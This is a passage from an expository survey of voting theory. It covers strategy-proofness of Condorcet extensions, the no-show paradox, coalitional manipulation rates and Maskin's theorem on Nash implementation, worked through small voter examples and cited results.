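If there is a fourth outcome d, such as dissolving the committee, that every voter ranks last in every state, she could impose d as a penalty for cyclic ballots. Nobody would then gain by creating a cycle, and the earlier argument about coalitions covers lies that lead to another Condorcet winner. But she must be sure that every voter ranks d last, and she must be willing to impose it even if a cycle appears by mistake.

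### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The difficulty extends beyond majority rule. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if voters can report any rankings and at least three alternatives can win, only dictatorships are strategy-proof. Campbell and Kelly use this theorem in their proof. With three or more voters, a Condorcet extension is not a dictatorship, since any voter's favourite loses when all the others share a different one. Every alternative can win, since it does when everyone ranks it first. So if there are also at least three alternatives, every single-valued Condorcet extension is manipulable in some profile.

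The theorem does not specify the profile in which a voter can gain by lying. Campbell and Kelly prove in *Are serial Condorcet rules strategy-proof?* (2002) that under every single-valued Condorcet extension, some voter can gain by lying in a profile that has a Condorcet winner. A planner therefore cannot ignore the theorem even if she expects every true state to have a Condorcet winner.

The four states give most of a proof when the number of voters is odd. If there are more than three alternatives, the extra ones go at the bottom of every ranking in the same order. The table then covers the cases in which the outcome at Z is a, b or c. Suppose the outcome is some other alternative d, and voter 1's true ranking starts with d, b, a, c, while voters 2 and 3 have the same rankings as in Z. Then b is the Condorcet winner, because voters 1 and 2 prefer it to a and c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer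 it to all the extra alternatives, including d. But voter 1 can get d by reporting the ranking from Z. This case also shows why a penalty outcome fails if even one voter might like it. The proof extends to larger odd electorates by adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings, who cancel out in every pairwise vote.

### Letting the rule choose a set

Both results concern rules that pick a single alternative. If the rule may return a set, and voters do not know how someone will later choose from it, whether a lie benefits a voter depends on how that voter compares sets. In 1977 Jerry Kelly proposed a very cautious comparison, in which a voter prefers the set X to a different set Y if they like every alternative in X at least as much as every alternative in Y. With strict rankings, X and Y can then share at most one alternative. A voter with the ranking abcd prefers {a, b} to {b, c}, but has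 no preference between {b} and {a, c}. A rule is Kelly-strategy-proof if no voter can ever obtain a set they prefer in this sense by lying.

The top cycle has this property. Let T be the top cycle under honest reports, and suppose a voter's lie changes it to a set T′ that the voter prefers. The voter's honest ballot already ranks each x in T′ above every other alternative y in T, so the lie cannot have gained x any votes against y.

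- If each set has a member that the other lacks, take an x that is only in T′ and a y that is only in T. Before the lie y beat x, so it still does. But then y cannot be outside the new top cycle while x is in it.
- Otherwise one set contains the other, and since they share at most one alternative, the smaller set has a single member z. If T is {z}, then z beat every other member of T′ before the lie and still does, so z is still the Condorcet winner. If T′ is {z}, then z beats every other member of T after the lie and must have beaten them before it, so z was already the Condorcet winner. Either way, the top cycle has not changed.

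Felix Brandt proved more generally that a set-valued rule is Kelly-strategy-proof if its choice never changes when an unchosen alternative falls in some voter's ranking. The top cycle meets this condition, and so do some rules that choose smaller sets, such as the bipartisan set. This set is defined using a game in which two players each name an alternative, and the player whose alternative beats the other's wins. With an odd number of voters, the game has exactly one optimal randomised strategy, and the bipartisan set contains the alternatives to which that strategy gives positive probability. In the earlier example with the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab, the optimal strategy gives equal probability to a, b and c and none to d, so d is in the top cycle but not in the bipartisan set.

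Kelly's condition is weak, although the Borda count violates it even when tied alternatives all win. In state A, voter 2's lie enlarges the top cycle from {a} to {a, b, c}, which does not count as a gain under Kelly's condition or Dasgupta and Maskin's. A rule that always returns four of five alternatives satisfies Kelly's condition no matter which four it returns, because any two such sets share at least three alternatives, so no voter can compare them.

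Sets also have to be large enough to leave voters uncertain about the outcome. Kelly and Campbell (1998), in *Incompatibility of strategy-proofness and the Condorcet principle*, find that when rules may select only one or two alternatives, strategy-proofness conflicts with even a weak form of the Condorcet requirement. Someone must also eventually choose from the set, and if voters know that the chair will pick the first alternative in alphabetical order, they again face a single-valued Condorcet extension.

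### Drawing lots

The planner can instead settle cyclic profiles by lottery. As shown in the previous section, no lottery rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one is strategy-proof for every utility function once certain cyclic profiles can occur. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) studies the case where the planner needs to deter only voters with particular utility functions from misreporting.

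Suppose there are three alternatives, and the rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws from all three with equal probability. Give each voter's first choice a utility of 1, the last choice 0 and the middle choice u. The draw is then worth (1 + u)/3, which equals u exactly when u is 1/2. In that case, a voter regards the draw as just as good as getting their second choice, and lying never pays:

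- If there is a true Condorcet winner, creating a cycle helps only a voter who ranks the winner last. That voter's honest ballot already counts against the winner in every comparison, so no lie can unseat it.
- If there is no true Condorcet winner, a lie helps only by making the voter's first choice the winner. The honest ballot already gives that alternative all the help it can.
- A lie that replaces one Condorcet winner with another never helps, as before.

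Voters have no incentive to lie in any of the four states only if the spacing is equal, so that u = 1/2. Let the lottery at Z give a, b and c the probabilities p, q and r, which need not be equal. In state A, voter 2 gets u by being honest and q + up by creating Z. Honesty also gives u to voter 3 in state B and voter 1 in state C, while creating Z gives them r + uq and p + ur respectively. If none of the three gains by lying, adding their conditions gives 1 + u ≤ 3u, so u must be at least 1/2. If Z is the true state, each voter can make their second choice win by moving it to the top. If none of them gains by doing so, adding their conditions gives 1 + u ≥ 3u, so u must be at most 1/2.

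The second half of this argument matters only if the true state can be cyclic. A planner who is sure that every true state has a Condorcet winner can therefore use the equal draw to deter all voters with u of at least 1/2. The draw does not deter voters who care mainly about their first choice, like the one with u = 0.3 in the previous section.

With four or more alternatives, the two conditions needed to prevent manipulation contradict each other. Stopping voters from escaping a cycle requires that their second choice be worth no more than halfway between their best and worst outcomes, while stopping them from creating one requires that their next-to-last choice be worth at least halfway. With three alternatives, the second choice is also the next-to-last, but with four or more it is strictly better. Lederer proves that no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can then be strategy-proof,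 even if every voter has the same known spacing of utilities. The result holds for five voters, seven voters and any number from nine upwards.

Lederer also describes a rule that is guaranteed to pick the Condorcet winner only when more than half of the voters rank it first. Otherwise, the rule draws one of the voters' first choices with equal probability. With three alternatives, it is strategy-proof for voters with u of at most 1/2, who are the hardest to deter from false reports in the analysis above. But in states A, B and C all the first choices differ, so it picks the Condorcet winner with probability of only 1/3.

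### Gaining by not voting

Voters can also change the profile by abstaining. A rule satisfies participation if no voter does better by abstaining than by submitting an honest ballot. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams noticed that the single transferable vote violates participation and called this the no-show paradox. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that every single-valued Condorcet extension also violates it when there are at least four alternatives and at least 25 voters. With three alternatives, however, maximin with ties broken alphabetically satisfies participation.

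Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number of voters to 12 and showed that it cannot go lower. They translated the requirements into a very large logical formula and used a computer to check whether any rule could satisfy it. No rule can do so for 12 voters, and the computer's output led to a proof short enough to follow by hand.

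The proof uses two consequences of participation. If x wins, x must still win after a voter who ranks x first joins the electorate or a voter who ranks x last leaves. The proof starts with ten voters, two with the ranking abdc, three with bdca, three with cabd and two with dcab. Exchanging a with d and b with c leaves this electorate unchanged, so we can assume that the rule picks a or b.

1. Two voters with abcd join. They must not be worse off than before, so the winner is still a or b. There are now 12 voters.
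2. Suppose the winner is a. Two bdca voters leave and an acdb voter joins, so a must still win. But c now beats each of the others by six votes to five.
3. Suppose instead that the winner is b. One dcab voter leaves, and b must still win. Then two cabd voters leave. They rank only d below b, so the winner is now b or d.
4. If it is b, two bacd voters join and b must still win. But a is now the Condorcet winner.
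5. If it is d, one abcd voter leaves and three dcba voters join, so d must still win. But b is now the Condorcet winner.

Every path ends in a contradiction. For up to 11 voters and four alternatives, the computer instead produced a rule that satisfies both requirements. The rule is a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries, one for each possible set of margins, and it picks a maximin winner in 99.8 percent of them. The limits differ for narrower classes of rules and for rules that return sets, as these results from Brandt and colleagues for four alternatives show.

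| Type of Condorcet extension | Participation possible up to | Impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the top of a ranking that agrees most with the voters (Kemeny's rule) | 3 voters | 4 voters |
| Picks a maximin winner | 6 | 7 |
| Picks any single alternative | 11 | 12 |
| Uses a lottery, for every possible utility function | 11 | 12 |
| Picks a set that voters judge by its worst member | 13 | 14 |
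| Picks a set that voters judge by its best member | 16 | 17 |

A committee of 11 choosing among four options can therefore avoid the paradox, but only with a rule that people would need the table to apply.

Moulin's theorem, like that of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, does not identify at which profiles the problem occurs. Felsenthal and Nurmi (2019), in *The no-show paradox under a restricted domain*, ask which rules are vulnerable when the full electorate has a Condorcet winner, and examine ten Condorcet extensions and six other procedures. The answer depends on the extension. Under Black's rule, which uses Borda scores when there is no Condorcet winner, a voter can gain by abstaining. In the earlier example, with three voters for abc, one for bca and four for cab, the rule picks a. If a voter with the ranking acb joins them, c beats both a and b by five to four and wins, so that voter's favourite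 wins only if they do not vote. In *The Strong No Show Paradoxes are a common flaw in Condorcet voting*, Joaquín Pérez calls this a strong form of the paradox. In the other strong form, a voter's last choice wins only because they voted. He found that most common Condorcet extensions are affected, with maximin among the few exceptions.

Under maximin, nobody can gain by abstaining when the full electorate has a Condorcet winner x. Suppose k voters who all prefer y to x abstain. Each of x's margins was positive and falls by at most k, so it stays above −k. Y's margin against x was negative and falls by exactly k, so it ends below −k. The worst margin of x is therefore better than that of y, and y does not win. A planner who expects every true state to have a Condorcet winner can rule out gains from abstention by choosing maximin, but she cannot rule out gains from false rankings.

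### How often can a coalition manipulate?

In a large electorate, a single ballot rarely changes the outcome, so simulations usually study coalitions. A profile is coalitionally manipulable if some group of voters could get an outcome they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares how well voting rules resist this kind of manipulation.

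Some Condorcet winners are safe from manipulation under every Condorcet extension. Durand calls x resistant if, for any two rivals y and z, more than half of the voters rank x above both. None of these voters would join a coalition to elect y, and their ballots alone keep x ahead of z. With three alternatives, x is resistant only if more than half of the voters rank it first, so the winners in states A, B and C are not resistant. With more alternatives, x can be resistant with far fewer first places. Suppose one of nine voters ranks x first, while four rivals each have two voters who rank that rival first and x second. For any two rivals, only four voters rank either of them above x, and the other five rank x above both.

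To compare the rules in theory, Durand uses a model in which each voter adopts one fixed reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking at random. For any θ above zero, a large electorate almost certainly has a Condorcet winner. Each rule also has a critical value of θ. Below it, the probability that a profile is manipulable approaches one as the electorate grows, and above it the probability approaches zero. For a resistant winner the calculation is short. A random ranking puts x above two given rivals with probability 1/3, so x is resistant in a large electorate if θ + (1 − θ)/3 is more than 1/2, which means that θ is more than 1/4. These are some of the critical values:

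| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | 14.3% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Black | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Borda count | 25.0% | 50.0% | 72.7% |

The rules in the second, third and fourth rows are Condorcet extensions. If θ is 10 percent, almost every large profile has a Condorcet winner, but almost every large profile is also manipulable under all three rules. The rarity of cycles among true states is therefore a poor indicator of how often coalitions could profit from creating one.

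Durand tested the predictions on two data sets. The first has 11,215 profiles derived from Netflix film ratings, with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,000 to 91,880 voters. The second has 10,044 profiles derived from political elections in the files of the organisation FairVote, with up to 299,107 voters. A program searched each profile for a successful manipulation under each rule. It left few cases undecided; the highest share was about 5 percent, for Dodgson's rule. According to Durand's earlier paper, *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), 99.30 percent of the Netflix profiles and 99.98 percent of the FairVote profiles have a Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting was safe from manipulation in 95.87 and 96.30 percent of them, respectively.

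The Condorcet extensions had higher manipulation rates than instant-runoff voting, in roughly the order that the model predicts. Among profiles with at least five candidates, the rates for maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young were within half a percentage point of each other in both data sets. The second group of extensions had higher rates, also within half a point of each other apart from the undecided cases for Dodgson's rule. Black's rule had higher rates still. All the rates were much lower in the FairVote data than in the Netflix data, so the ranking of the rules is more reliable than any particular percentage.

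The FairVote profiles are random variations on only 162 elections, with incomplete ballots filled in at random. The test also treats recorded ballots as honest. It counts a profile as manipulable even if success would take thousands of voters who know all the other ballots and whose opponents don't respond, so actual manipulation should be much rarer.

A planner who wants the low rates of instant-runoff voting does not have to give up the Condorcet winner. She can pick the Condorcet winner if the ballots have one and use instant-runoff voting otherwise. *Does the Condorcification of a Voting Rule Reduce its Manipulability?* (2016) reports that, for a large class of rules, adding such a clause never makes a profile manipulable that was safe before. The reason is simple for rules under which any majority can elect x by ranking it first:

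- If the clause changes the honest outcome from w to x, a majority prefers x to w and could already have elected x under the original rule.
- If it does not change the honest outcome, a lie that succeeds under the new rule either leads to the same result under the old one or makes some y the Condorcet winner. In the second case, y beats the honest outcome on the false ballots. The liars already preferred y, so a majority truly prefers it and could have elected it under the original rule.

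## Can the Condorcet function be implemented in Nash equilibrium?

In states A, B and C, no mechanism can both deliver the Condorcet winner and give every voter an action that is best whatever the others do. Nash equilibrium is less demanding, because each voter's action only has to be best against what the others actually do. If there are three or more voters and every possible state has a Condorcet winner, some mechanism delivers that winner in every Nash equilibrium. If states like Z are also possible, there is usually no such mechanism.

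Both answers follow from a theorem that Eric Maskin circulated in 1977, at first without a complete proof of its second half. He published it in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999).

### Maskin's theorem

The theorem uses two conditions on a social choice rule:

- Maskin monotonicity: if the rule picks x in one state, and x falls against no other alternative in anyone's ranking in a second state, the rule also picks x in the second state.
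- No veto power: the rule picks any alternative that all voters, or all but one, rank first.

The first half of the theorem is that any rule that a mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. The second half is that, with three or more voters, every rule that satisfies both conditions has a mechanism that implements it in Nash equilibrium.

The first half has a short proof. Suppose a mechanism implements the rule, and the rule picks x in some state. Then some combination of actions is an equilibrium with outcome x in that state, so no voter can reach an outcome they prefer to x by changing only their own action. Now take a second state in which x has not fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. Each voter can reach the same outcomes as before and still prefers none of them to x, so the same actions are still an equilibrium with outcome x. Because the mechanism implements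 the rule, the rule must pick x in the second state.

Many familiar rules fail this test. Suppose three voters have the ranking abc, two have bca and two have cba. Plurality rule, which counts only first choices, picks a. If the last two voters change to bca, a has not fallen against anything, since they ranked it last before and still do, but b now wins by four first choices to three. Maskin and Sjöström report that if voters can have any strict rankings of three or more alternatives, no mechanism implements plurality rule, the Borda count or Copeland's rule in Nash equilibrium, even weakly. (Copeland's rule picks the alternative with the best record of pairwise wins and losses.)

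### Testing the Condorcet function

In the plurality example, b is the Condorcet winner both before and after the change. More generally, suppose that every state has a Condorcet winner and all rankings are strict. If x is the winner in one state, then for each rival y, a majority prefers x to y. If x does not fall against any rival in anyone's ranking when we move to a second state, those majorities still prefer x, so x is still the winner. The Condorcet function is therefore monotonic on any such family of states.

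The Condorcet function also satisfies no veto power when there are at least three voters. If all but one of the n voters rank x first, x gets at least n − 1 votes against every rival, which is a majority when n > 2. By Maskin's theorem, some mechanism therefore implements the function on the full Condorcet domain, and the same mechanism works on every smaller family.

With two voters, "all but one" means a single voter, so no veto power requires the rule to pick both voters' favourites. A function cannot do this when the favourites differ. On the full Condorcet domain they never differ, so the planner can let voter 1 decide. The difficulty arises when the planner also wants to cover profiles with different favourites, for instance by picking one of the weak Condorcet winners. Maskin proved, as did Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, that if two voters can have any strict rankings, the only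 implementable rules that never pick an alternative when both voters prefer another are dictatorial. This is partly because, when two voters contradict each other, the planner cannot tell which of them departed from the agreed message.

The no veto power condition is not necessary for implementation. Maskin and Sjöström give an example with three voters in which the rule picks whichever of a and b the majority prefers, and also picks c if all three voters rank c first. When exactly two voters rank c first, the rule violates no veto power because it does not pick c, but a mechanism still implements it. Vladimir Danilov found a stronger form of monotonicity that is necessary and sufficient for implementation when there are at least three voters and all strict rankings are possible.

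### When voters can be indifferent

Strict rankings matter for this result. If voters can be indifferent, x does not fall against y as long as every voter who liked x at least as much as y still does, so a voter can go from preferring x to being indifferent between x and y.

Suppose three voters choose between a and b. In the first state, two of them prefer a and one prefers b, so a wins by two votes to one. In the second state, the first two voters are indifferent and the third still prefers b. If indifferent voters count for neither side, b now wins by one vote to none. But the voters who weakly preferred a to b in the first state still do, so monotonicity requires the rule to pick a. The proof of Maskin's theorem shows that any equilibrium that led to a in the first state is still an equilibrium in the second, because the two voters who became indifferent gain nothing by deviating.

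Monotonicity is restored under a weaker definition of winning, where the rule picks every alternative x unless more than half of all voters strictly prefer the same rival y to x. If x does not fall in any voter's ranking, everyone who strictly prefers y to x in the second state also did so in the first, so their number cannot grow. In the example, this rule picks only a in the first state and both a and b in the second. The planner must therefore accept either outcome in the second state, including the one that nobody strictly prefers.

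Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues (2021) prove in *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* that, when voters can be indifferent and winners can tie with their rivals, picking all such winners is monotonic wherever there is at least one. This does not contradict the example, because their version of monotonicity applies only when every strict preference for x stays strict, which rules out the change made there. So their result does not establish that the rule is implementable when voters can be indifferent.

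### The canonical mechanism

To prove the second half of the theorem, Maskin constructed a single mechanism that works for every rule satisfying the two conditions. For the Condorcet function, each of the n voters names a state, proposes an alternative and chooses a whole number from 1 to n. Three rules determine the outcome.

1. If all voters name the same state and propose its Condorcet winner, that alternative is the outcome.
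2. If all voters but one name the same state and propose its Condorcet winner x, the planner looks up the dissenter's ranking in that state. If the dissenter's proposal is below x in that ranking, the proposal is the outcome. Otherwise the outcome is x.
3. In all other cases, the planner adds up the numbers and divides by n. The remainder is the number of the voter whose proposal becomes the outcome, with a remainder of 0 standing for voter n.

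The second rule gives a dissenter only alternatives that the others say the dissenter dislikes, because a voter who asks for such an alternative gives the planner a reason to think that the others are lying.

In the three-state example, if the true state is A, the rankings are abc, bac and cab, and the Condorcet winner is a. If all three voters name A and propose a, the outcome is a. Voter 1 already has their favourite. Voter 2 prefers b to a in state A, so the second rule rejects a proposal of b. Voter 2 could get c, but likes it less than a. Voter 3 would like c, but the second rule rejects it for the same reason. No voter gains by dissenting, so it is an equilibrium for all three to report the state honestly and propose a.

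In the first section, a simpler mechanism, in which voters named the state, had a second equilibrium where everyone answered "B". Suppose that here, too, everyone names B and proposes b while the true state is A. In state B, voter 3 has the ranking cba. If voter 3 proposes a, the mechanism accepts the proposal, because a is below b in that ranking. But voter 3's true ranking is cab, so they prefer a to b and gain by proposing it. Voter 1 also prefers a to b but cannot get it, because voter 1 has the same ranking in both states. The table lists all six ways the voters can agree on a false state.

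| True state | State that everyone names | Outcome if nobody dissents | Who gains by dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | b | voter 3, by proposing a |
| A | C | c | voter 1, by proposing b; voter 2, by proposing a |
| B | A | a | voter 2, by proposing c; voter 3, by proposing b |
| B | C | c | voter 1, by proposing b |
| C | A | a | voter 2, by proposing c |
| C | B | b | voter 1, by proposing c; voter 3, by proposing a |

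Monotonicity guarantees that every row has such a voter. If x wins in the false state but not in the true one, then some voter must rank x above some y in the false state but below y in the true one. That voter can propose y and get it. The proposal only has to upset the false agreement, so y need not be the true Condorcet winner.

Messages with one dissenter are not an equilibrium in these states either. Suppose the true state is A, voters 1 and 2 name A and propose a, and voter 3 names C and proposes c. The outcome is a. But voter 2 can trigger the third rule by naming B and proposing b, and can choose a number that makes the remainder 2, which gives voter 2 their favourite, b.

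Under the third rule, any voter can win by changing their number. If the three numbers are 1, 2 and 3, they add up to 6, the remainder is 0 and voter 3's proposal is the outcome. Voter 1 could have won by choosing 2 instead of 1, and voter 2 by choosing 1 instead of 2. Since the three voters have different favourites, at least two of them always want to deviate.

In other states some voters share a favourite, and disagreement can then persist in equilibrium. Any voter without their favourite could use the third rule to get it, except possibly one, so the outcome must be the favourite of all voters or all but one. No veto power ensures that the social choice rule picks such an outcome.

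### Objections to the integer game

Economists like the third rule least of any part of the mechanism. It exists only to eliminate equilibria, and no committee would settle disagreements by computing a remainder. The rule also works less well if voters choose their numbers at random, a possibility the theorem as stated above does not cover. Suppose the true state is A. Voter 1 names A and proposes a, voter 2 names B and proposes b, voter 3 names C and proposes c, and each draws a number from 1 to 3 with equal probability. Each proposal then wins with probability one third, and no voter can change those odds by choosing a particular number.

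The only deviation that might help a voter is to copy another voter's state and proposal. Voter 1 can get b for certain by copying voter 2, and voters 2 and 3 can each get a for certain by copying voter 1, but in each case this is the voter's second choice. If voters assign a utility of 1 to their first choice, less than 1/2 to their second and 0 to their last, they all prefer the lottery. The mechanism then has an equilibrium in which the Condorcet winner loses with probability 2/3.

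Maskin and Sjöström concede that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic. They are meant to show which rules are implementable, and anyone with a particular application would look for something simpler. Some simplification is possible in general. In the canonical mechanism, each voter names the state by describing the rankings of the whole electorate. Saijo's *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin-Williams Theorem* (1988) shows that each voter need only report their own ranking, one neighbour's ranking, an alternative and a number. With 101 voters and three alternatives, this reduces each voter's possible messages from more than 6^100 to 10,908, though voters still play an integer game.

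*Legitimacy of collective decisions* (Kirneva and Nuñez, 2023) shows how to implement the majority's choice between two options in Nash equilibrium. Ordinary majority voting does not do this. If there are five voters and all of them vote for b, no single voter can change the result, so this is an equilibrium whatever they prefer. The paper cites a result by Siyang Xiong that all simultaneous voting mechanisms in which extra votes never hurt an option have this problem and implement only dictatorial rules. Kirneva and Nuñez's bloc formation mechanism avoids this problem by asking voters for more than a vote.

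Suppose there are 2p + 1 voters. Each votes for one of the two options and nominates p other voters. A bloc is a group of at least p + 1 voters who all vote for the same option and nominate only one another. If a bloc forms, its option wins. If none forms, the planner draws lots, and each option's chance is the share of all nominations that went to voters who voted for it.

For example, suppose that voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer a, and voters 4 and 5 prefer b. If the first three vote for a and nominate each other, they form a bloc and a wins. They have what they want, and the other two cannot break the bloc, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose instead that all five vote for b, with these nominations:

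| Voter | Prefers | Nominates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | a | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | a | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | b | 1 and 5 |
| 5 | b | 1 and 4 |

Voters 1, 4 and 5 form a bloc, as does the whole group, so b wins. But if voter 1 votes for a and keeps the same nominations, no bloc is left. Four of the ten nominations went to voter 1, so a then wins with a probability of 40 percent. Voter 1 prefers this to b winning for certain, so the original votes were not an equilibrium.

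The general argument is similar. Whenever the messages produce a bloc, there is a smallest bloc contained in all the others, and any of its members can destroy them all by switching their vote. Since this smallest bloc contains more than half of the voters, at least one member prefers the majority's option. A bloc for the minority's option therefore cannot occur in equilibrium. A lottery cannot either, because supporters of the majority's option can always raise its chances by voting for it or nominating more people who vote for it, until they have a bloc.

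This answers the objection well for two options but leaves the problem open for three. The danger it addresses may also be small in practice. Kirneva and Nuñez themselves note that many people believe the bad equilibria of ordinary majority voting rarely occur, because they require some voters to vote for the option they like less.

### Adding state Z

Now suppose that Z, with the rankings abc, bca and cab, is also a possible state. The planner still wants a in state A, b in B and c in C, and would accept any outcome in Z, but every choice of outcome in Z would violate monotonicity.

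| Outcome picked in Z | Second state | The only change from Z | What monotonicity requires there | Condorcet winner there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | C | voter 1 moves c above b | a | c |
| b | A | voter 2 moves a above c | b | a |
| c | B | voter 3 moves b above a | c | b |

In each row, one voter swaps the two alternatives that the rule did not pick in Z. The picked alternative does not fall relative to any other alternative, so the rule must also pick it in the second state, where it is not the Condorcet winner. So no mechanism can implement a Condorcet extension on these four states. *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) uses the same one-voter change to show that Maskin monotonicity is incompatible with picking every Condorcet winner.

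Letting the rule pick a set does not help, because the table excludes each alternative separately and the rule has to pick at least one. Weak implementation does not help either, because a mechanism that weakly implements a Condorcet extension fully implements some rule that picks a subset of the extension's choices, and that rule is also a Condorcet extension.

The top cycle shows how Maskin monotonicity differs from set-monotonicity, the condition that *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) uses to establish Kelly-strategy-proofness. Set-monotonicity applies only when an unchosen alternative falls. In Z the top cycle contains all three alternatives, so set-monotonicity allows it to shrink to {c} in state C. Maskin monotonicity requires a to stay, because any Nash equilibrium that leads to a in Z is still an equilibrium in C.

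Yonta Mekuko and colleagues extend the argument to larger electorates by replacing each voter in Z with a group of equal size and adding one or two voters where the total is not a multiple of three. Their proof covers three or more alternatives and any number of voters from three upwards except four. The argument does not extend to four because if a fourth voter with the ranking abc joins the three in Z, c's majority over a becomes a tie and a becomes a weak Condorcet winner.

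### Which families of states are affected?

The Condorcet function can be implemented when every state has a Condorcet winner. When voters can have any rankings, no Condorcet extension can be implemented, apart from small exceptions such as the one with four voters. *Preference domains and the monotonicity of condorcet extensions* (Healy and Peress, 2015) studies the domains between these two cases and finds that monotonicity fails on all of them.

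The finding holds if "between" means that the family contains the full Condorcet domain and at least one profile where every alternative loses to some other. Suppose the rule picks x in such a profile, and a majority prefers y to x. Let everyone in that majority move y to the top of their ranking. They already preferred y to x, so x has not fallen relative to any alternative, and monotonicity requires the rule to keep picking x. But a majority now ranks y first, so y is the Condorcet winner. The new profile is in the family, so the rule must pick y alone. With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, every alternative loses to some other in any profile without a Condorcet winner, so adding one such profile is enough.

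This is stricter than the corresponding result for strategy-proofness. Adding the earlier nine-voter profile, with three voters for each of abc, bca and cab, to the full Condorcet domain gives no individual a reason to lie, but it violates monotonicity, which compares states in which many voters' rankings differ. If the rule picks a at this profile, the three voters with abc can all change to acb. This makes c the Condorcet winner, even though a has not fallen relative to any alternative in any voter's ranking.

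The finding does not hold for every family that includes a state without a Condorcet winner. Suppose the only possible states are Z and U, and in U all three voters have the ranking abc, so a is the Condorcet winner there. If the planner wants b in Z, she can let voter 2 choose between a and b, since voter 2 picks a in U and b in Z. If she wants a in Z, she can choose a without asking anyone. If she wants c in Z, she can let voter 3 choose between a and c.

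The rule can be implemented even when Z is combined with two of the three original states. If the possible states are A, B and Z, the planner can pick a in Z. When the state changes from Z to A, a rises and the rule still picks it, as monotonicity requires. When it changes from Z to B, a falls below b in voter 3's ranking, so monotonicity requires nothing. No two voters share a favourite in any state, so no veto power holds trivially and the canonical mechanism implements the rule. Implementation therefore depends on whether the family contains states that contradict every possible choice in Z. A planner who cannot rule out cycles may still be able to rule out one of those states.

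### How much agreement does a monotonic rule need?

If voters can have any strict rankings, a planner who insists on Nash implementation has to give up some Condorcet winners. Amorós measures how many by asking how large a group of voters must be to guarantee that the rule picks their shared first choice and nothing else. For a Condorcet extension the answer is a bare majority. For monotonic rules with n ≥ 3 voters and m ≥ 3 alternatives, the smallest possible number is

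n − ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋,

which is also Greenberg's threshold for always having an unbeaten alternative.

The key lemma generalises the argument about moving y to the top. Suppose a rule is monotonic and, whenever k voters rank an alternative first, picks only that alternative. Then the rule never picks an alternative x when k voters prefer the same rival y to it. If it did, those k voters could move y to the top of their rankings. Since x would not fall relative to any alternative, monotonicity would require the rule to still pick x, but y would have k first places and so should be the only choice.

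With 100 voters and three alternatives, the formula gives 100 − 33 = 67. Suppose 34 voters have the ranking abc, 33 have bca and 33 have cab. Then 67 voters prefer a to b, 67 prefer b to c and 66 prefer c to a. Each alternative has a rival that at least 66 voters prefer to it. If 66 first places were enough, the lemma would exclude all three alternatives, leaving no possible outcome. So at least 67 first places are necessary.

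They are also sufficient. Consider the rule that picks every alternative x for which no rival has 67 voters preferring it to x. By Greenberg's theorem, at least one such alternative always exists. The rule is monotonic, because the number of voters who prefer a given rival to x cannot rise unless x falls relative to that rival in some voter's ranking. If 67 voters rank y first, the rule picks only y, because those voters prefer y to every rival and no rival can have 67 voters preferring it to y. In the profile above, the rule picks only a. The rule also satisfies no veto power, so the canonical mechanism implements it.

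The drawback for the planner is considerable, because every monotonic rule must in some state allow an alternative even though at least 66 of the 100 voters share a different favourite. Suppose the rule picks a in this profile, and the 33 voters with bca then change to cba. The rule must still allow a, although 66 voters now rank c first. If the rule instead picks b or c in the original profile, a similar change leaves it allowing that alternative although 67 voters share a different favourite.

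Amorós's conclusion that no Condorcet extension is monotonic when all strict rankings are possible has one exception, the case of four voters and three alternatives. There the formula gives 4 − 1 = 3, a bare majority, and the rule that picks all weak Condorcet winners is a Condorcet extension that always picks something and satisfies both of Maskin's conditions. A committee of four choosing among three options can therefore implement a Condorcet extension in Nash equilibrium if it accepts ties. For every other combination of at least three voters and at least three alternatives, the formula gives more than a bare majority.

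### Enlarging the rule until it is monotonic

A planner can also start with the rule she wants and add alternatives only where monotonicity requires them. In 1995, Arunava Sen proposed measuring how far a rule is from monotonic by the smallest enlargement that makes it monotonic.

For states A, B, C and Z, the rule needs only one change. If the planner picks a in Z, she must allow a as well as c in state C. The enlarged rule satisfies both of Maskin's conditions, so a mechanism implements it. But in state C, some equilibria of this mechanism lead to c and others lead to a, although voters 2 and 3 both prefer c. If the planner picks b in Z, the same problem arises in state A instead, and if she picks c, it arises in state B.

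When all strict rankings are possible, the additions can be much worse, and how much worse depends on the original rule. Amorós states that after the smallest enlargement of any Condorcet extension, the agreement needed to guarantee a sole winner is exactly n − ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋. This is correct for maximin. Some alternative always avoids a defeat by that many votes, so every maximin winner does too, because its worst defeat is the mildest. The threshold rule above therefore chooses every maximin winner. Since that rule is already monotonic, the enlargement never has to go beyond it.

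For the top cycle, however, the formula gives only a lower bound. In the earlier example with the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab, the top cycle contains d, although every voter prefers c to d. If all three voters move c to the top, d does not fall relative to any other alternative. Any monotonic enlargement of the top cycle must therefore include d when every voter ranks c first.

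## Does a sequence of majority votes select the Condorcet winner?

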